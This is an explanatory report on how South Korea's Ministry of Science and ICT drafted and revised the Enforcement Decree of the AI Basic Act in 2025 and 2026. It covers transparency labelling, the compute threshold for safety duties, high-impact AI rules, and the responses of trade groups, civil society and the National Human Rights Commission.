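# How South Korea wrote the Enforcement Decree of its AI Basic Act, 2025 to 2026

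## What is the Enforcement Decree, and how was its first draft prepared?

The Enforcement Decree of the AI Basic Act is a presidential decree that contains the working rules for South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills into one, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, drafted the decree during 2025, and the Act and decree both took effect on 22 January 2026. Some English sources translate the Act's Korean title as the AI Framework Act.

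Much of the Act is about building up the AI industry. In the article list of the official English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), Articles 13 to 25 cover technical standards, training data, start-ups, data centres and similar matters, while most of the duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36. Those duties apply to "AI business operators", which are either AI developers, which develop and provide AI, or AI deployers, which offer products or services using a developer's AI. Users, who only receive the product or service, have no such duties. A briefing from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), lists three kinds of AI that bring operators under the rules: generative AI, high-impact AI, and high-performance AI, which is trained with a very large amount of computation.

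The definition of high-impact AI shows how the Act and the decree work together. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that the system must be capable of significantly affecting human life, safety or fundamental rights, and that its use must fall in a listed field. Ten entries on the list are specific, including energy supply, medical devices, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and loan decisions, and the assessment of school pupils. The eleventh covers other areas that a presidential decree prescribes, so the government can add a field without going back to the Assembly.

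Legislators also left other thresholds to the decree, including the amount of training computation that triggers the safety duties and the size at which a foreign company must appoint a domestic agent, a representative in Korea. A company reading only the Act in early 2025 could not always tell whether these rules applied to it. Legislators deferred some of these decisions to get the bill passed. When the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December 2024, there was still disagreement about its scope and about copyright in AI data, and MSIT answered that follow-up legislation could deal with such points, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported.

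Three kinds of document fill in the details of the Act, and they differ in legal force. Article 75 of the Constitution, reprinted in the Ministry of Government Legislation's guide to drafting administrative rules (*행정규칙 입안심사 기준*), allows the President to issue decrees on matters that an Act specifically delegates and on whatever is necessary to carry the Act out. Such a decree is law and binds companies. According to the ministry, which is the government's in-house legal office, a decree may not contradict the Act, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision on whether it does.

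A ministerial notice (*gosi*) ranks below the Enforcement Decree. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Korean Legislation System* places administrative rules of this type at the bottom of the hierarchy, as internal guidelines for officials. But Korean courts treat a notice as binding on people outside the government when an Act or decree delegates a detail to it, because the notice then completes the higher rule. The notice on AI safety is of this kind, since Article 32 of the Act assigns the details of the safety duties to the minister. MSIT's guidelines explain how the ministry thinks a company can meet its duties. They are not law, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them, but few compliance departments will ignore them, since MSIT enforces the Act.

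### From ministry draft to promulgation

The government makes a presidential decree on its own, without a vote in the National Assembly. The Ministry of Government Legislation's handbook of legislative work, *법제업무편람* (2026), sets out the steps for officials.

The responsible ministry writes the draft, often after a project team or research institute has worked through the policy. It then consults the other bodies whose work the draft affects and gives them at least ten days to reply. It must consult the Ministry of Justice on penalties, the Fair Trade Commission on limits on competition, and the National Human Rights Commission on anything affecting the protection of human rights. Ten days is short, but one objecting ministry can hold up a draft because the State Council, South Korea's cabinet, acts unanimously by custom. Formally, it can adopt a decree with two-thirds of the members present.

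During the legislative notice, which is separate from a ministerial notice, the ministry publishes the full draft online with a regulatory impact analysis, and anyone may comment. The ministry may begin this stage while it is still consulting other ministries. Article 43 of the Administrative Procedures Act sets a minimum notice period of 40 days, though an English summary from the Korea Legislation Research Institute still gives the older figure of 20. A ministry can shorten the period only in special circumstances, such as urgency, and after consulting the Minister of Government Legislation. It must also send the draft of a presidential decree to the responsible Assembly committee within ten days, for information.

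The ministry decides which comments to accept. It must give each commenter an answer with reasons, and it attaches an account of how it handled the important comments to the papers for the State Council. If it later adds duties or changes the substance in a way the public could not have commented on, it must open a new notice for that part. The Ministry of Government Legislation reminds officials of a 2019 judgment in which the Seoul High Court held a provision void because the authority had not opened a new notice. This rule gives a ministry short of time a reason to avoid large additions late in the process.

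Two reviews follow. A draft that creates or tightens regulation goes to the Regulatory Reform Committee, which has ten days to decide whether the regulation is important. The review ends there unless the committee decides that it is, in which case it completes a full examination within 45 days of the request. Lawyers at the Ministry of Government Legislation then check the draft's wording, its consistency with the Act and other statutes, and whether its rules are workable. After that, the draft goes to a meeting of vice-ministers and then to the State Council. The Prime Minister and the ministers concerned countersign, the President signs, and publication in the official gazette completes the promulgation.

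The Ministry of Government Legislation estimates that the whole process takes at least about 90 days: 40 days for the legislative notice, a month for the two reviews, two weeks for the vice-ministers and the State Council, and a week for signature and printing. Officials therefore work backwards from the day the parent Act takes effect. A ministry should request legal review at least 45 days beforehand, and the government's tracking system shows a yellow light if no legislative notice has opened by the 90-day mark. For the AI Basic Act, the 90-day mark fell on 24 October 2025 and the 45-day mark on 8 December.

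### The task force, January to September 2025

MSIT planned to finish the subordinate rules well before those dates. On 13 January 2025 it presented its annual work plan to Choi Sang-mok, then acting president, and promised the rules in the first half of the year, according to Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부, 2025년 업무계획 발표* (2025). On 15 January, the day after the cabinet approved the Act, the ministry announced that six task-force teams would start work as early as that day. MLex's *South Korea AI law to take effect in January 2026* (2025) summarised the planned package as one enforcement decree, one ministerial notice on the safety duties, and four guidelines. The guidelines would cover the criteria for high-impact AI with examples, the responsibilities of companies that provide it, impact assessment, and transparency. Drafts of all six documents would be ready for public consultation by the end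 of June.

The first draft of the decree was finished quickly, and MSIT listed it among its March results in a public progress report on 7 April. Shin & Kim's *과기정통부 국정 핵심과제 3차 국민보고 관련 시사점* (2025) reports that a task force of 80 experts from industry, universities and research institutes had met in full session and settled the draft, along with the general direction of the guidelines. The ministry would next consult Korean and foreign companies, academics and civic groups on both, and refine them.

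By September, the ministry had involved "more than 80" private-sector experts and held 74 meetings, an official told Asia Business Daily in *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. That is a little over two meetings a week from mid-January. The official said the meetings were used to collect opinions from various fields, so it is unclear how many were working sessions of the teams and how many were hearings with outside groups.

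The experts are harder to identify, because no membership list, minutes or breakdown of the teams appears to be public. There were six teams and six planned documents, so each team may have handled one document, but that is a guess. "Private-sector" here probably means anyone outside government, which would fit the April description's mention of academics. Neither account of the membership mentions civic groups. In April the ministry named them among those it would consult once a draft existed, so on the public record companies and researchers helped write the first version and civic groups had a chance to respond to it. An individual member may well have had ties to a civic organisation, but nobody outside the ministry can check that without a list.

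No draft had been published by the end of June. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts this as a missed deadline and dates the first release to 8 September. After the impeachment of President Yoon Suk Yeol, voters elected Lee Jae Myung on 3 June, and Bae Kyung-hoon later replaced Yoo Sang-im as science minister. The change of government could plausibly explain why a text that had existed in some form since March was held back, but the timing is the only evidence for this. The guidelines, which in April were only a direction, may have needed the extra months anyway.

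### The National AI Strategy Committee and the September timetable

Lee Jae Myung had promised in his campaign to lead AI policy himself through a stronger version of the existing National AI Committee. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 created its successor, the National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the President. According to Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), membership rose from 45 to 50, the number of vice-chairs rose from one to three, and the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business joined. The committee could now set long-term national strategy, coordinate policy between ministries and check whether they carried it out.

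The committee held its launch meeting four days later, on 8 September, where MSIT reported the draft subordinate rules. The agenda also included the direction of a national AI action plan, a plan for a national AI computing centre and the committee's own rules of procedure, as Seungmin Helen Lee describes. Reporting to the committee is not a legal step in making a decree, but it put the draft before the President and a wide group of ministers two months before the formal notice. It also made the rules part of a programme that aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. "AI regulatory innovation" was one of the programme's twelve strategic fields, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). MSIT's presentation of its draft likewise emphasised promotion and the minimum necessary regulation. There is no sign that the committee rewrote the text.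 It spent that autumn on the action plan, holding about 100 meetings in three months.

The draft of 8 September had 34 provisions. On 17 September, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), MSIT added drafts of two ministerial notices and five guidelines and began consulting industry on them. The package had thus grown from six documents to eight. The ministry said in September that it would gather opinions that month, open the legislative notice in October and finish by the end of the year, but it missed the October and year-end dates.

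| Step | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rules public | By end of June 2025 | 8 September (decree); 17 September (notices and guidelines) |
| Legislative notice opens | October 2025 | 12 November 2025 |
| Decree enacted | By end of 2025 | 21 January 2026 |

The September plan had little slack. At the 90-day minimum, a notice opening on 1 October would have produced a decree on 30 December. MSIT opened the notice on 12 November, according to MLex's *South Korea publishes draft of AI law's decree for public comments* (2025). That was 71 days before the Act took effect and 19 days past the yellow-light mark. The comment period ran for the 40 days the law requires, until 22 December. The ordinary deadline for requesting legal review had passed two weeks before the period closed.

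The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act came into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced Enforcement Decree*. The steps after a legislative notice normally take about 50 days, and MSIT had 30. It may not have skipped any steps, because the Ministry of Government Legislation can begin a preliminary review while a notice is still open. The delay came mostly from earlier in the year. The Assembly had allowed twelve months between promulgation and effect, twice the normal minimum under the government's rules, but almost eight of those months passed before the public saw a draft. MSIT had to make any changes in response to the formal comments in the last 30 days, while also completing any remaining reviews.

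## What did the September and November 2025 drafts require?

According to TÜV Rheinland's *Legislative Notice for the Enactment of the Enforcement Decree*, MSIT released the draft decree on 8 September 2025, the draft notices and guidelines on 17 September, and a revised decree (MSIT Notice 2025-970) on 12 November. Bae, Kim & Lee's list of the documents includes two that were not in the January plan: a notice on the responsibilities of companies that provide high-impact AI, and a guideline on the safety of high-performance AI. Some summaries, including Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, date the whole package to 8 September.

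A word-for-word comparison of the two drafts is available only for Article 22(2). The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, printed both versions in a filing of 22 December. For the rest, the comparison relies on summaries by the ministry, law firms, journalists and trade groups. Summaries can omit clauses, so a rule that appears only in accounts of the November draft may also have been in the September draft.

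MSIT explained its choices mainly as "minimum regulation", a phrase that Jeon (2025), in *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act*, connects with the government's wish to make the AI industry more competitive. The draft only partly fits that description. It let compliance with other laws count and set a higher safety threshold than the EU's, but it also required companies to publish details of how they manage risk. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea unveils draft AI decree*, reported that MSIT planned to delay fines for at least a year but kept the other regulatory provisions despite requests from industry.

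### Defence exemption and industry support

The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or national security, and Article 2 of the draft specified which tasks qualify. Because of the word "solely", a company that sold the same image-recognition system to the army and to hospitals would presumably still have to follow the Act for its hospital customers. The ministry noted that the EU's AI Act also exempts national security uses.

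Articles 11 to 19 dealt with support for the industry. Articles 11 to 16 set out which projects the government could support, such as research, building training datasets and business adoption of AI. Articles 17 to 19 covered regional AI clusters, the agencies that run them, and sites where companies can try out their products. The draft also set rules for designating and running an AI Policy Centre, which would work on policy and international norms, and an AI Safety Research Institute. BSA did not object to any of these provisions in its filing.

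### Transparency

Article 22 of the draft specified how operators must meet the notice and labeling duties in Article 31 of the Act. Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI, to label the output of generative AI, and to give clear notice when AI-made sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality.

An operator could give the advance notice in a contract, manual or terms of service, on a product label, in an on-screen message, or on a sign where it provided the service. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade group, summarised these options in its comments on the September draft (CCIA, 2025). Operators did not have to give notice if the use of AI was already obvious or if they used the system only for internal business, and the minister could add other exceptions. For deepfakes and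 other realistic output, operators had to consider users' age and physical condition, since a caption alone, for example, would not help a blind user.

MSIT changed the rule on ordinary labels between the two drafts. In September, Article 22(2) let an operator label generative AI output in a form that either people or machines could read. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology issued draft Enforcement Decree* (2025) describes this as recognizing invisible watermarks, which are signals in a file that software can detect but people cannot see. The November draft still allowed machine-readable labels, but it required an operator using one to tell people at least once, by a message, voice or similar means, that generative AI had made the output.

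Under the September text, the operator of an app that draws cartoons, for example, had to give the general advance notice but could label the images with only a hidden mark in each file. Under the November text, the operator would also have to provide a message that people could notice. BSA asked the ministry to restore the September wording, partly because the draft transparency guideline still accepted invisible labels by themselves.

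The same revision removed a duplicate duty, which BSA's criticism mostly leaves out. An operator that already gave clear notice that a realistic image or video came from AI no longer needed a separate label under Article 22(2). The November draft might therefore have reduced the work for the operator of a photorealistic image generator, even though it added work for the cartoon app's operator.

### High-performance AI and the compute threshold

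Article 23 set the threshold for the Act's safety duties at 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs to train a model. This figure is the total for all of training. Some accounts wrongly describe it as a rate per second, including Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*, BSA's filing, and an English translation of the ministry's November press release. The confusion comes from the abbreviation, since "FLOPs" can mean a number of operations and "FLOPS" usually means operations per second. A computing cluster that sustained 10^19 operations per second would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold.

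The annex to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the 10^26 threshold alongside the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. MSIT had already released a draft with that figure three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law on 29 September. At the ministry's briefing on 17 September, officials cited a US national security memorandum rather than the California law, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

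The safety duties applied only to systems that met the computation threshold and two further criteria. Article 23 allowed the ministry to add criteria based on technical progress and risk, and the ministry did so in the draft safety notice. The system had to use state-of-the-art AI technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. Baker Botts describes the computation and risk tests as alternatives, but BSA quotes the notice as applying the further criteria in addition to the threshold, and Bae, Kim & Lee read it the same way.

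Operators of systems that met all the criteria had to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for accidents, and send the results to MSIT. According to Baker Botts, the draft notice set deadlines of three months after confirmation that a system was covered, one month after a major change or new risk, and seven days after a serious incident, with annual reports after the first submission. Lee points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case its operator has two sets of duties.

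A company can estimate where it stands before it trains a model. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text on which it trains. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens, the calculation is:

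6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

The result is 90% of the Korean threshold and nine times the EU's. With the same number of parameters, the model would reach 10^26 at about 1.67 × 10^13 tokens, or 11% more data. A developer this close to the threshold could not rely on the rule of thumb, because later rounds of training might push the total over it. The draft safety guideline therefore covered which computation to count and when to count it. It allowed theoretical estimates, statistical methods and hardware logs.

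At the September briefing, MSIT said that no Korean or foreign model yet met the standard, but that it expected some would soon. The first claim was already doubtful, at least on computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the training of large models, has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If that is roughly right, at least one model had passed the computation threshold in Article 23 before the ministry published it. To meet the standard, the model would still have had to satisfy the notice's other two criteria.

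### High-impact AI and deemed compliance

Articles 24 and 25 set out how to decide whether a system was high-impact. The ministry would consider the system's field of use, the particular features of that field, and the severity and frequency of the risks to life, safety and fundamental rights. The draft guideline turned the Act's two-part definition into two steps, first the field and then the effect. To judge whether the effect was significant, an operator would consider, among other things, how much the AI added to existing risk.

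An operator that was unsure could ask MSIT for confirmation. The ministry could consult an expert committee, whose advice was not binding. Baker Botts notes that the courts would make the final decision in a dispute.

Article 26 covered the duties of operators of high-impact systems. The Act already required operators to manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and document what they had done. The draft also required them to post the main points on their website, leaving out trade secrets, and to keep their records for five years.

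It also contained two rules against duplicate work. Under Article 26(2), which BSA numbers 26(3), a deployer did not have to repeat measures the developer had already taken, unless the deployer had significantly changed how the system functioned. Under Article 26(5), if a company had taken the same or similar measures under another law, the ministry would treat it as having met the corresponding duties in the AI Basic Act. This is known as deemed compliance.

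MSIT worked on the second rule with other regulators, including those for food and drugs, finance, nuclear safety and personal information. The ministry gave the Digital Medical Products Act as an example, and Asia Business Daily added the Electronic Financial Transactions Act. A maker of AI diagnostic software that met the safety standards for digital medical devices would not have to prove the same things again to MSIT. Since the rule was in Article 26, it appears to have covered only the duties for high-impact AI, so the company would still have needed to check the transparency rules separately.

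### A hiring tool under the November draft

If a developer builds a system that scores job applications and a recruitment platform offers it to employers, the platform is an AI deployer. The employers are its users because they receive the service.

The platform would first have to tell the employers that the service used AI, which it could do in the contract or on the screen. Article 22 would not clearly require it to tell job applicants, because the score affects them but they do not necessarily receive the service. The case for treating applicants as users would be stronger if they used the system themselves, for instance in an automated interview.

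Hiring is one of the fields listed in the Act, but the platform would still need to assess how much the scores affected people's rights. A system that rejected applicants automatically would be a much clearer case than one that only sorted applications by date. If the platform asked MSIT for confirmation on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, the ministry would have 30 days, until 21 February, to reply. It could extend this once by 30 days, to 23 March, and would have to tell the platform in writing why and for how long.

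The September draft, as CCIA summarises it, also allowed the platform to contest the answer by asking for a second review within ten days. The ministry would then consult experts and reply within 30 more days. If everyone used the full time, the process would end on 2 May, 100 days after the first request. A company would have to decide in the meantime whether to launch the product, and CCIA wanted protection for companies that went ahead in good faith.

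If the tool was high-impact, the platform would have to publish the main contents of its plans for managing risk and explaining the scores, its measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person supervising the system. It would have to keep the supporting records for five years. The explanation plan would have to cover the main criteria behind a score and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible.

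The platform might be able to rely on the developer's work for some of these measures, depending on whether it had changed the system significantly. BSA complained that the draft did not make clear whether fine-tuning (extra training on a company's own data) would count as a significant change. Under the draft guideline, a company that built a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system would be in the position of a developer, so a platform that built its scoring tool on a general chatbot model could not pass the duties back to the model's maker.

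Finally, the platform would have to make an effort to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights. Asia Business Daily reported in September that the Act does not make the assessment compulsory. Article 27 listed seven items for an assessment to cover, and the ministry's press release explained several of them with examples from recruitment.

| Item in Article 27 | How it could apply to the hiring tool |
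|---|---|
| People affected | Job seekers |
| Fundamental rights affected | Right to equality |
| Nature and extent of the effect | Discrimination against applicants by gender |
| How people use the system | Recruitment staff consult the score |
| Measures and methods of assessment | Review by outside experts; internal criteria |
| Prevention of risk and recovery of losses | Outside feedback; a compensation policy |
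| Plan for improvements | A customer response centre; guidance on the website |

The platform could carry out the assessment itself or pay someone else to do it. The fourth item could greatly affect the result, because staff have more room to correct an error if they only consult the score than if the score decides who gets an interview.

### Foreign companies and investigations

Article 28 set out when an AI business operator without an address or office in Korea had to appoint a domestic agent. Any one of these conditions was enough:

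- total sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $750 million at Jeon's exchange rate;
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea;
- a request from the ministry for data after an incident involving the company's AI service.

The ministry measured total sales at the company's headquarters, so a large foreign company could meet the first test with very little business in Korea. BSA wanted the ministry to count only revenue from Korean users. Jeon notes that the tests for total sales and users resemble those in South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, while the test for AI sales was new. The AI sales threshold of 10 billion won could also cover much smaller companies that specialise in AI.

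The Act allows MSIT to demand documents or visit a company's premises when it suspects certain violations, including after a complaint. Article 31 of the draft let officials decline to investigate if they already had enough evidence, or if someone had complained for an improper purpose such as private gain or obstructing official work. MSIT said it had based these standards on existing laws about administrative investigations and civil petitions. A company that avoided an inspection under the first exception could still face a corrective order, since the ministry would already have its evidence.

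### Other differences between the drafts

Outside Article 22(2), the summaries show little change between September and November. Accounts of both versions include the compute threshold, the 30-day period for confirmation and its extension, five-year record-keeping, the contents of an impact assessment, the grounds for not investigating, and the recognition of compliance with other laws.

The November press release mentions that MSIT must explain an extension of the confirmation period in writing, but CCIA's summary of the September article does not. Jeon's September article gives only the sales and user tests for appointing a domestic agent, while the ministry's November list adds the request for data after an incident. MSIT may have added both rules in response to comments, or the earlier summaries may have left them out.

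## What did companies, civil society and the human rights commission ask for?

The Ministry of Science and ICT collected opinions in two rounds. The first was a survey that began on 17 September 2025 and covered the whole package. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, put the drafts on its website and accepted comments until 21 January 2026, according to the ministry. The second was the legislative notice, which ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025 and covered only the decree. The survey closed on the day the decree was promulgated, so the last comments could have influenced only the notices and guidelines.

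The ministry does not appear to have published the comments or said how many it received, but some organisations released their own. BSA filed comments on 2 October and 22 December, and CCIA (2025) commented on the September draft. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made its recommendations in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). Similar filings from Korean company associations are hard to find, so the public record is clearer about what foreign technology companies wanted.

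The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, made eight requests. The fullest public account of them is *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, a joint statement of 29 December by unions, lawyers, consumer groups and digital rights groups. These groups supported the Commission, so the emphasis may be partly their own. They date its opinion to 21 December, the day before the comment period closed. But they also date the legislative notice to 16 November, four days after it was actually issued, so their dates may not be reliable.

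The required consultation with the Commission may not have taken place. Chang Yeo-kyung, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, said in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* that it had not. In November the ministry named bodies it had consulted, and the Commission was not among them, although the list gave only examples.

On 24 December the ministry named five issues that had drawn significant comment: the definition of operators and their different duties, transparency, safety, the confirmation of high-impact AI, and the duties of high-impact operators. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reports that the ministry gave one general answer to all five, which was that it would finish the decree with "minor amendments" and try to address the main points in the notices and guidelines. It would also set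 up a team of experts to help smaller businesses. Most of the ministry's reasons on particular points are in its explanation of the November draft.

### Operators, users and affected people

CCIA complained that the rules often referred to "AI business entities" without specifying whether a duty fell on developers or deployers. It wanted the decree to define a user as the person who finally receives the AI product or service, which would exclude companies that build AI into their own services. It also wanted a deployer to take on the developer's duties if it substantially modified a general-purpose system for a high-impact use the developer had not intended. The draft guideline already came close to this but was not legally binding.

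Civil society groups were more concerned about organisations that buy finished AI products. Sangeun Lee (2025) reported in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* that the draft rules treated hospitals using AI for diagnosis, employers using it for hiring and banks using it for loans as mere users. They would not have to explain their use of AI to anyone.

Chang described the problem in an interview with Kim Seong-yi, *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026). A global company develops a general model, a Korean company such as KT adapts it, and a hospital buys the adapted model. The legal duties end with KT, so a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis cannot demand an explanation from the hospital. In Chang's similar example from hiring, a public institution's only explanation for rejecting an applicant is that its supplier's program gave them a B.

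The Commission asked for rules to protect "affected persons" such as patients, job applicants and loan applicants. The Act defines this term and mentions affected persons in its basic principles, but Chang said the Act contains no specific measures to protect them.

CCIA's definition might have helped some of these people, although CCIA wanted to move duties away from developers. For example, a bank that built a purchased model into its own loan service would be a deployer. An employer that only read scores on a recruitment platform would probably still be a user, and the National Assembly would have to amend the Act to give that employer an operator's duties.

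### Transparency

Labels for AI output mattered mainly to the companies, and none of the Commission's eight requests dealt with them. BSA also argued against November's extra notice for machine-readable labels, saying that a duty to give notice "at least once" was unclear for services that generate content continuously, and that too many notices would lead users to ignore them. It preferred technical standards such as C2PA, which records a file's origin in its metadata. But few people check metadata, so a hidden label alone would do little to inform ordinary viewers.

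BSA also asked for an exemption for minor edits, such as cropping a picture or removing background noise. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. The ministry could have granted this request fairly easily, since Article 22 already allowed the minister to add exceptions.

BSA changed its position on who should do the labeling. In October it welcomed a draft guideline that gave the duty to the company providing the final product or service, because this excluded the developers of underlying models. In December it asked that whoever published or distributed realistic images, sound and video should have to label them, and only if they became public. BSA argued that publishers know the context better than the companies that supply the tools. But Article 31 of the Act gives this duty to AI business operators, and many publishers are ordinary users. A decree could not transfer the duty to those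 users, so BSA's proposal could have left nobody responsible for labeling some deepfakes.

CCIA asked the ministry to accept one clear label for both of the Act's labeling duties and to recognize compliance with comparable foreign rules. The November draft partly met the first request by removing the second label for realistic output. CCIA may have influenced that change, but other commenters may also have asked for it.

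ITIF opposed compulsory labels altogether. It argued that people can easily remove watermarks, and that Koreans who get used to labels may trust unlabeled AI content on foreign websites. It addressed this objection to the National Assembly because the labeling duty comes from the Act.

### Safety and the compute threshold

BSA and CCIA both wanted the ministry to stop using training computation as a measure of risk. CCIA gave the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered as capable as models the rule would cover. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, that is:

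6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about 3% of the Korean threshold and also below the EU's. The example therefore supports CCIA's criticism of computation as a test, but lowering the Korean threshold tenfold would not have brought this model under the rules.

CCIA warned that the threshold would mainly affect American developers and could conflict with South Korea's trade commitments. The threshold applied to companies of every nationality, so this argument depends on which companies train the largest models. CCIA also weakened its case by calling the safety requirements "not onerous" and in line with what companies already did voluntarily.

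The Commission wanted the computation threshold lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 because no system in South Korea had reached 10^26. The ministry had followed American standards in choosing the higher number. It could have adopted the Commission's number in the decree, but it could not have removed the computation test, because Article 32 of the Act bases its requirements on computation and leaves only the amount to the decree.

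The trade groups also wanted the safety duties to apply to AI models, but the same article refers to AI systems. BSA explained that one language model can be part of hundreds of systems, including chatbots and translation tools, and CCIA feared that companies would have to repeat the same risk assessment for each system.

Some of their other requests were easier to fit within the Act. CCIA wanted the ministry to review the threshold regularly, exclude fine-tuned versions of a model, and put all three criteria for the safety duties in the decree itself. BSA wanted a procedure for companies to show that a model did not pose a serious risk. In October it had also asked that companies be allowed to keep safety records in-house unless the ministry was investigating actual harm. But Article 32 requires operators to submit their results, and BSA left the request about records out of its December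 filing.

### Which systems are high-impact

CCIA suggested shortening the wait for the ministry's confirmation, for instance to 15 days, for systems that were clearly unlikely to be high-impact. Another option it suggested was a safe harbour, under which a company that reasonably judged its system not to be high-impact could launch it without liability if the ministry later disagreed. The ministry could have shortened its own deadline by decree, but a safe harbour would have been harder to justify because it would suspend duties that the Act imposes.

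ITIF pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft specified how often companies had to check whether a system was high-impact. They might have to check every year, after each major update, or only before launch.

The Commission and civil society groups wanted more systems to count as high-impact. The Commission said the decree should define the high-impact fields specifically and include, at a minimum, systems that other countries prohibit, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Sangeun Lee gave the example of robotic patrol dogs at a Hyundai Steel plant in Dangjin, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. Under the draft rules, surveillance technology generally qualified only if it directly threatened life or physical safety.

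If that account is right, the ministry read the Act narrowly, because the Act's definition also covers significant effects on fundamental rights. The ministry could have added workplace surveillance to the list of fields by decree. In November it said only that it would work out the criteria for each sector with the responsible ministries.

The decree could not have banned such systems. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, told Sangeun Lee that the Act contained no prohibitions, unlike the EU's. The digital rights groups APC and Jinbonet (2025) had made the same complaint, and had also objected to the Act's weak penalties and its exemption for defence.

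### Duties of high-impact operators

BSA, a trade group, asked the ministry to delete the rule that excused a deployer from measures the developer had already taken, even though the rule reduced companies' duties. Besides citing the uncertainty about fine-tuning, BSA argued that some duties only make sense for the deployer. For example, a developer cannot supervise how a bank's staff use a loan-screening system. The draft guideline on operators' duties also gave deployers their own tasks, including identifying risks that appeared during use.

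BSA's October filing opposed compulsory certification by outside bodies, which it said could expose trade secrets and personal data. The draft did not require such certification, since the Act only requires operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand. BSA did not repeat the objection in December.

CCIA wanted to remove or greatly narrow the duty to publish risk-management measures. It argued that the Act does not require publication, and that the exception for trade secrets did not protect personal data or security information. The first argument was serious, because the ministry had added this duty in the decree. The ministry could have let regulators see the documents without making companies post them online.

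The trade groups and the Commission also differed on several details:

| Subject | November draft | Trade groups | Human Rights Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Five years | No change sought | Ten years |
| Developers' help for deployers | An effort to cooperate | No change sought | A binding duty to cooperate |
| Conducting impact assessments | By the operator or a third party | Deployers mainly responsible; equivalent international assessments accepted | Check the intended purpose; assess again before major changes |
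| Access to impact assessments | No specific right for public bodies | No request | Public bodies can demand the documents |

Chang criticised the draft rules for limiting impact assessments to matters such as privacy and discrimination, and for neglecting social rights such as health and labour. The first part seems too strong, because the ministry's November examples included the rights to life, health and education, though not labour rights. The draft left the assessments to operators. Chang also wanted affected people and the Commission to take part, and the Commission asked for human rights experts to have a role.

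### Defence and investigations

At least two of the Commission's requests fell outside the ministry's five issues. One concerned AI for defence and national security, which the Act exempts. The draft allowed the director of the National Intelligence Service, the defence minister and the police commissioner to decide which systems were exempt. The Commission considered this too broad and wanted the National AI Strategy Committee to review their decisions. The ministry could have changed who applied the exemption, although only the Assembly could remove it.

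The Commission also wanted to delete the exceptions in Article 31 of the draft, which listed cases in which officials could decline to investigate, because the Act did not authorise the decree to create them. BSA wanted more limits on investigations. It said that a complaint alone should not be enough to start one, and that officials should need a court's permission to enter a company's premises. The Act already lets the ministry make such visits, so requiring court approval would probably have needed an amendment to the Act.

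### Was the draft nearly empty, or too strict?

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, called the framework largely an "empty shell". Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, was right that the ministry had chosen not to add any high-impact fields and had set a computation threshold ten times the EU's. Both decisions about the decree left more companies outside the rules.

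Some of Min's other examples are weaker. Min said the rule for deployers freed most businesses that use AI from significant responsibility, but the rule had conditions and did not remove the transparency duties. Min also said the domestic agent rule would affect only the largest technology companies, although the test for AI sales could also cover smaller specialists. The maximum fine of 30 million won is low for a large company, but the Act sets that limit, so the ministry could not raise it by decree.

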